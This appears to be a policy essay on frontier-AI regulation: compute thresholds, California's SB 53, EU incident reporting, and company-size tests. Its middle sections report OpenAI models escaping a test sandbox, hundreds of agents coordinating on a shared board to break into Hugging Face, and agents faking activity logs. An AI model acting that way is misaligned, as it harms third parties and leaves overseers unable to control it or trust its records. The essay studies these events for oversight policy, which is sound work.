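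As early as February 2025, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some probably were, but most of those it released in 2026 evidently were not.

McCandlish named no models and gave no totals, so a model could have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or a tenth of that. He also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that a follow-up post said the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes training a teacher model, generating synthetic text or repeated calculations. Counting them could change whether a model exceeds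 10^26 FLOP.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from hardware data, replied in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement.

Outsiders had put those models far above the threshold. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that was "probably Mythos 5". *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, calculates the same figure for Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes that a company devoted 300 megawatts to one training run, enough to power about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Together, the chips could perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months at 40 percent utilisation.

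That calculation assumes that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the company used 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform about 6.5 × 10^26 operations in the same time. American state laws count operations regardless of their precision, so two developers could use the same machines for the same period and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

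*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a lower estimate of about 3 × 10^26 for the largest training runs of 2026. None of these figures comes from a developer, and the two forum estimates rest on such similar assumptions that neither independently confirms the other.

McCandlish's statement has already changed at least one outside estimate. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's mid-sized Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. After the statement, he guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and half as much chip time as he had assumed, which lowers the estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25. If the new figure is right, a careful outsider had overestimated the compute by a factor of about four and wrongly placed the models above California's threshold.

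Anthropic most likely has a few very large models above 10^26 and a larger group of strong ones below it. If so, 10^26 is a poor marker of where advanced capability begins. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is less affected, because many of the models below 10^26 could still exceed it.

### Filters and fixed safeguards

Compute is still a good way to separate very large models from very small ones. Suppose the best developers get ten times as much capability from each operation as the worst. An excellent model trained with 10^23 FLOP would match a poor one trained with 10^24, but both would be far behind a typical model trained with 10^26. Near the threshold, however, an excellent model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would match a poor one trained with 3 × 10^26, but only the poor one would be covered.

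A disclosure filter can tolerate that error better than a rule that sets safeguards by compute. Suppose a law requires strong protection against theft for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because such models can help someone build a weapon. If developers later reach the same ability with 10^25 operations, the law won't cover their models. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that the threshold must then come down, and warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Meanwhile, developers of large but less capable models would have to pay for safeguards they might not need.

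When a disclosure rule misses a model, the public lacks a document, which can be serious if the model is one of the most capable in the world. Lawmakers can cover more models with little downside by lowering the threshold. They can also attach duties to the company instead of to each model. In California, a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, however small its other models are. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first at the companies that spend the most on compute, so a threshold may still identify the companies developing the most capable models after it has stopped identifying the models themselves.

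California benefits only partly from this, because it requires transparency reports for new frontier models, and a model below 10^26 does not count as one even if a frontier developer made it. Regulators may therefore get the least information about efficient models, which would be evidence that the threshold is out of date. In Anthropic's case, the information came from a voluntary post on social media. A state could get much of this missing information by requiring frontier developers to report the compute and main test results of all their leading models, including those below the threshold.

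## What disclosure rules revealed and missed in 2026

A compute threshold that picks out the right companies is still of little use if the reports it triggers contain nothing worth knowing. Most of the American evidence on this comes from California's SB 53, because similar laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. In February 2026, SB 53 gave outsiders a way to challenge OpenAI over a new model. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and state officials said the law did not require a report.

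### What companies must disclose, and to whom

SB 53 has two tiers: all frontier developers, and the large ones with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enacted text, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives them these main duties:

| Duty | Developers covered | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | The public |
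| Safety framework, reviewed at least once a year | Large only | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Large only | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers; large ones must also offer an anonymous internal channel | The attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company |

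The basic transparency report contains little information. A developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, most of which a customer could find on a product page. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, a document that leading companies were already publishing with new models, so the law partly made an existing practice mandatory.

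Neither tier has to publish the model's training compute. Readers of a transparency report therefore can't tell whether the model was above 10^26 operations, and outsiders who suspect that a company failed to publish a required report have no official figure to check. The omission is odd because the law uses compute as a trigger. A rounded total would reveal very little about a company's methods, though companies might object on those grounds.

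Safety frameworks can contain much more. A large developer must describe, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The company chooses its own rules, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of them, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalty section covers only large developers, so the act imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but no fines for ignoring them.

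SB 53 gives large developers a reason to weaken their safety frameworks, because California can fine them for breaking their own rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Competition alone could explain these changes. The law at least makes them easier to spot, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

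Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents, but SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who noticed a model behaving dangerously would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act's whistleblower protections are broader than the rest of it in one respect, because they cover dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. A safety employee can therefore report a problem with a model trained on fewer than 10^26 operations.

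### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 don't expect these documents to make models safe on their own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain how the law applies it. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

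The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives further reasons for the incident reports. Companies know far more than governments about what their models do, and may be reluctant to admit serious failures. People also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and real incidents can help settle that disagreement in a way predictions cannot.

The approach is sensible when nobody yet knows which safety practices work, but it depends on checking companies' disclosures, and SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The law does not require audits or outside tests. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but it has no express power under the law to inspect a company's records or question its staff. In 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, on independent AI verifiers and auditors, which may fill part of the gap.

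The summaries of risk from internal use could be very valuable, since companies often use their strongest models before anyone else can. But a company only has to summarise the assessments it has carried out, and it can replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one that it proposes itself.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well the system is working. Companies file incident reports and internal-risk summaries through a confidential portal run by the Cal OES cybersecurity centre. Both are exempt from California's public records law, as are whistleblowers' reports. From 2027 Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone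 is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguards

The public documents have already led to one serious dispute about compliance. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards for models in that category, to guard against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

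OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

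This is roughly what a disclosure law should make possible. An outside group compared a company's promises with its account of what it had done, and the company had to defend itself in public and faced a possible fine if it was wrong.

But the case also shows that a company loses little by writing vaguely. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but OpenAI described its statement as a clarification of rules it already had. The difference matters because a company that settles the meaning of a safety rule only when it releases a model can choose a meaning that the model satisfies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading. They also couldn't tell from the required disclosures whether GPT-5.3-Codex was above 10^26 operations. If it wasn't,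 the legal duty to follow the framework might not have covered it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much more serious test came on 16 July 2026, when the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. The company had been testing internally how well they could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face in search of information about the test, although nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack a real company.

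Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on their own, had found a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also reports that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In this debate, "threshold" can mean the compute line of 10^26 operations, the amount of harm that makes a risk catastrophic, or the whole definition of a reportable incident. Each would need a different fix, so it matters which one excluded the attack.

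The attack probably fell outside the reporting duty because of the kind of event it was, not because of the compute line. OpenAI is a frontier developer, since Epoch AI lists its GPT-4.5 above 10^26. But the duty covers only incidents involving a frontier model, so it could apply only if at least one of the models in the attack was also above the line. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released. Without compute totals for them, an outsider can't rule out the compute line as a second obstacle. The state's own explanation, however, did not involve model size. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean companies to report every cybersecurity incident to the state.

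The statute has four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of conduct, but there is no sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage |
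| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack comes closest to the fourth kind, the only one that doesn't require injury or damage. Only that definition excludes safety evaluations, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and asking a model to attack a practice target is not obviously asking it to fake its logs. If the agents faked logs to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion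 may not apply.

The state could still argue that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the act leaves undefined. The agents were looking for information about a test, and there is no sign that they meant to hurt anyone. But hundreds of agents worked together to attack a real company without their developer's knowledge. It is hard to think of much better evidence, short of a disaster, that the risk of losing control of a model is higher than people had assumed.

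The definition of an incident kept the attack out of California's reporting system, though this is less certain than Snow's statement suggests. LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether the attack would have to be reported under any of the three state laws, though New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. In December, Bauer-Kahan's office still considered it unclear whether companies had to report any of the year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Lowering the compute threshold would not have settled the question. Reducing the number of deaths in the definition from 50 to one would not have settled it either, because nobody was reported hurt.

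The models were unfinished, but that was probably not the main obstacle either. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would help cover a model that had not yet reached 10^26 operations. But the current definition of an incident does not require a company to have released the model, and the report form must include whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's other suggestion would change more, by extending the law to conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

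Other duties in SB 53 may have applied in the meantime. OpenAI's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must follow that framework. If it did not, the state could seek a penalty even though OpenAI owed no incident report.

### The same attack under European law

OpenAI also told the European Commission's AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

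The duty applies to providers of models with systemic risk, for which the compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The larger difference is in what counts as an incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers an event or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

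This definition has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. Serious harm to property is probably the closest match for the attack on Hugging Face. A breach of fundamental rights rules might also apply if the agents took personal data, but KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data.

The European definition covers more partly because it is vaguer. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or loosely described, and that companies have complained about the confusion. A cautious company may report an incident, while another could decide that the harm was not "serious" and not report it. An incident in which the harm was only potential, such as an escape that staff stopped before the model reached anyone else's systems, would also be harder to fit under the definition.

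OpenAI's report to the AI Office therefore doesn't prove that the law required one. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That seems wise, since a regulator wants to hear about doubtful cases as well as clear ones.

The Act also requires more of the provider once an incident qualifies. The provider must "keep track of, document and report" the relevant information and possible corrective measures, whereas California's form can be very short.

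### What a California report would have added

If Snow had decided that the attack did qualify, OpenAI could have met SB 53's requirements for a report in a paragraph. The reporting system must collect four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

The public could not have gotten that paragraph through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but officials may redact details from it that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Most people would have had to wait for the combined report in 2027, which might list the attack as one anonymous incident among several.

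The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to delay publication for a few weeks while a company fixes a weakness. It is less convincing months later, when other developers could learn from a full account.

The report might also have reached the state after the news did. If the 15 days began when OpenAI connected the attack to its test, the deadline would have fallen in early August, after OpenAI had gone public in July. In this case, the public learned about the attack sooner, and in far more detail, through voluntary disclosure than it would have through SB 53.

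That is a reason to improve the reports more than a reason not to require them, because voluntary disclosure depends on what a company is willing to admit. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it first, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret once it knew its models were responsible. The company had noticed irregular activity as early as May, when a report might have given the state some warning. Mission Local also describes a separate incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of OpenAI's connection from Reuters, not from the company.

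Nobody knows how many other incidents companies have not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon after OpenAI did, which might mean that these companies are unusually open or that the problem is common. Mandatory reporting would help determine which explanation is right, provided it covered near misses. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said after the incidents that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

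California lawmakers are nevertheless using evidence to improve the rules, as supporters of "trust but verify" hoped. The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends expanding incident reporting. When the Governor announced the report, he cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. But the most important evidence in the Hugging Face case came from the victim, from OpenAI's own announcement and from researchers to whom the company gave access.

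### Evidence that companies need not keep

An incident report is mainly useful as the start of an investigation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep.

SB 53's only rule about keeping information is that a company that redacts part of a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover the material an investigator would most want after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, such as the models' instructions, records of what the models did, copies of the versions involved and the warnings that staff received. A company could promptly file an accurate incident report and then delete all of this material without breaking SB 53, although other laws might forbid it.

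Keeping records matters even more when models may have tampered with some of them. If models can fake part of a log, an investigator needs other records to compare it with, preferably ones the models couldn't reach. A rule about evidence would therefore have to cover how companies make records as well as how long they keep them.

OpenAI restricted the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. They could therefore tell the public a good deal about what the agents did but much less about the company's conduct, which is at least as important to a regulator deciding whether a developer took reasonable care.

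State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. The vetoed bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have shown whether OpenAI was following its own safety procedures before the models escaped. A yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks, but an auditor would have had the right to ask questions that METR and Redwood could not pursue.

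Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that SB 53 never required it to disclose, but only if the company still has them, and some may remain sealed.

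## Where to set the line, and who bears the cost

Almost any rule for large AI developers would cover OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face. It is harder to decide whether a rule should cover smaller companies. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a start-up could train a model with 10^25 FLOP for about $7 million, and complying with a duty could be a serious expense for it but a trivial one for OpenAI. Legislators have to decide how many developers a law should cover, and which facts about a developer should determine whether it is covered.

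### Four things a law could measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four kinds of test:

| What the law measures | Example | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, total revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | Small companies with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute, money spent on training | Expensive models, which are usually more capable | Cheap models that are dangerous or used badly |
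| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | The ability that worries legislators | Abilities that nobody has tested for |
| Its impact | Number of users, use in hiring | Products that many people depend on | Models that a company uses only internally |

The report's basic advice is to match the criterion to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare small businesses can use headcount or revenue. If it fears misuse, it can use models' test results, and if it fears widespread harm, it can look at how many people use a model and for what. Character.AI, with more than 21 million American accounts, would have stood out on a measure of impact, though its models were almost certainly too small to meet California's compute threshold.

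This advice is hard to apply to some duties, because test results and user numbers come too late. A law can hardly require a developer to choose training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. The report also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, because an earlier AI rule in New York suggests that many will not comply. Compute thresholds have the same weakness as long as developers report their own totals.

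The report raises the most doubts about general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic looked small by headcount in 2025. A large retailer that was only experimenting with AI, meanwhile, could exceed a revenue threshold. SB 53 avoids this last problem because its revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. But a company with billions of dollars from investors and no product or revenue would stay in California's lighter tier, however powerful its models were.

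### Regulating companies by research spending

A test based on research spending would cover that company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes rules for any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building the most advanced systems, and expected that group to change much more slowly than the models. Ball had already criticised compute thresholds in 2024.

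Part of their case is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, and get a system more dangerous than one large model. Rules for the company can cover all of these risks.

Developers constantly modify and combine their models, so a law that requires a report with each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would avoid this problem by having companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they had found in the models they were training, storing or using. Under this rule, nobody would have needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations to tell whether OpenAI had to report on it publicly.

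It is also unclear which compute should count. A developer might restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its later computation might count as training. Two states could settle these questions differently, and the same model would then be a frontier model in only one of them.

Spending is hard to count too. A company that buys $5 billion of chips and uses them for five years could record $5 billion in the first year or $1 billion in each. The sample law covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with roughly human-level reasoning across many tasks, and a company could argue at length over whether its work fits that description. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the risk that developers will split their spending among several companies, but reply that courts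 and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in so small an industry. Their reply is persuasive about shell companies but less so about ordinary accounting choices.

The larger weakness is that a spending test misses developers who achieve a lot with little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the biggest companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem. They still think those rules would be needed, because the newest dangers would probably appear at the biggest companies first.

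A lower spending threshold would reach more developers. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill has no compute test and would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the price of computation halved, the same amount would buy 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. As chips improve, developers can therefore do larger training runs without reaching a fixed dollar threshold, and they can reach a fixed compute threshold for less money.

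### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants to combine the two. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

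David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected at once. He wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

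Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If compliance cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be 29 percent of the cost of a training run at 10^25 FLOP, by Heim and Koessler's estimate, but only 0.3 percent at 10^27. Anthropic's framework also requires more than disclosure, including a security programme and regular review by an outside evaluator, so complying with it could cost considerably more than complying with SB 53. As chips get cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford a model above the threshold.

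The best argument for a threshold of 10^25 is that not all strong models use close to 10^27. Anthropic's chief architect says a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Efficiency gains will probably further reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The company has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it already does much of what the framework would require and later entrants would have to catch up. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, describes the rules as a way to raise the price of entry. But the proposal would also cover far more of Anthropic's own models than a threshold of 10^26 would.

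The company-size condition removes most of Sacks's objection, assuming the bill kept it. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used, and nor would an independent developer. For a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $2 million would be 0.4 percent of revenue. Small firms might gain an advantage over large ones, because they could release equally powerful models without the paperwork.

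His word "eventually" is still partly justified. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will pass it each year. A well-funded start-up could also spend $1 billion on research before earning anything, although it can afford a compliance team.

Huxiu reckoned in October that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI met both conditions. That is probably too few, since Nvidia has trained a model with an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and surely spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But even three times as many companies would be a small part of Silicon Valley.

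### How many models will cross

Forecasts give some idea of how quickly a rule based on compute alone would spread. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first projected the world's total AI computation, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated the share that would go to training released models and divided it among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent ranges:

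| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

A second forecast, made with a different method, gave similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

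The public record is well behind both forecasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list had three models above 10^26. It would need nine more by the end of the year to reach even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found that it fitted, but this was a weak check because they had built the method on data from those same years.

Developers have probably trained fewer very large models than expected and not disclosed some of those they did train. Reasoning training reduced the need for larger initial training runs, and outsiders believe a few undisclosed training compute totals are far above 10^26 FLOP.

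Counts of models above 10^25 are no more reliable. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33 models above that threshold, eight of them without a numerical estimate, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. CSIS counted only about 18 from Epoch AI's data in May 2026, presumably because it left out the more speculative entries. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4 × 10^25 in the older list to above 10^26 in the newer count. A regulator relying on these estimates would have changed its mind about whether California's law covered the model, even though the model was the same.

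The burden of a law depends on the number of developers, which grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including Mistral in France, Huawei in China and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. At the same ratio, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 60 developers. An American law would probably cover fewer, because established companies keep releasing new models and the law would not apply to models offered only abroad. Still, a few dozen developers would be a lot of work for a small state office, and some of them would be young companies of the kind Sacks has in mind, so his warning would be much stronger if the law had no company-size condition.

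### Ways to change the number

The forecasts are a reason to raise a compute threshold, so that regulators are not overwhelmed, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, so that it still covers models with the same abilities. Any method of updating the threshold has to favour one of these aims over the other.

A compute threshold fixed in statute is the easiest kind to plan around. A company that starts designing a model today knows what the law will require when it finishes, and no official can quietly change the threshold to help or hurt a particular company. But the threshold goes out of date, and a busy legislature may not update it.

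California has tried to reduce that risk by requiring its Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The recommendations must take account of new technology, scientific research and accepted standards. They can cover both the compute threshold and the revenue test, so the department could recommend counting research spending as well as revenue, which would catch rich companies with no sales.

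Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade the legislature. The department may also struggle to find good evidence, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute totals. It needs information like Anthropic's statement about its Claude models, which came from a post on X only weeks before the deadline.

Another method is to let an agency change the threshold. An agency can act faster than a legislature and hire people who understand the technology, but it can also make mistakes or come under political pressure. For example, an administration that disliked a company could lower the threshold just far enough to cover it. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and calls for safeguards against too much discretion, but it doesn't specify how far the agency could change the criteria on its own.

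The leaked bill seems to have been less flexible in other areas. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic has said it will revise the language on state laws.

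A legislature could also keep most of the certainty of a statute while allowing faster changes. For example, it might let an agency move the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 with a year's notice, but require new legislation for larger changes.

The third method is to tie the threshold to the largest models. For example, a regulator could reset the line every three months at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 15 new models a year would qualify under such a rule, with almost no growth between 2025 and 2028, though the plausible range runs from 6 to 35. A regulator could use a forecast like this to plan its staffing.

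A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would depend on a figure that companies keep secret. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line would be 5 × 10^25. If it used 1.3 × 10^27, as two outside estimates suggest for Anthropic's Mythos, the line would be 1.3 × 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. A company could exempt its rivals from the law by training a much larger model. Yet a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer because another company has built a bigger one. A relative threshold is therefore a poor way to decide which models need protection against theft, though it makes sense for deciding which models a small office should study first.

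A company-size condition can resolve the conflict between raising the compute threshold and lowering it. The threshold can be low enough to keep up with more efficient training, while the size condition stops the number of regulated companies from growing too fast. The drawback is that small developers with powerful models go unregulated. California's two tiers work better than a complete exemption, because smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents. A legislature could lower the threshold for those inexpensive duties to 10^25 FLOP and keep the costly ones for large companies.

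### Two conditions in California's SB 27

California's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, shows how a combined test can go wrong. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's main duties would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computation and staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. These duties are much heavier than those in SB 53. They include a limit on the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier research, and a waiting period before the company can use a new model to speed up that research.

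Requiring both tests makes a rule narrower and more precise. Suppose that each test alone would catch 90 percent of the developers the legislature wants to cover and 20 percent of the others, and that the errors are unrelated. A law that requires both would catch 81 percent of the first group and only 4 percent of the second. A law that requires either one would catch 99 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second. In reality the errors overlap, because compute costs money, so the difference would be smaller. But the choice between "and" and "or" can matter as much as the thresholds.

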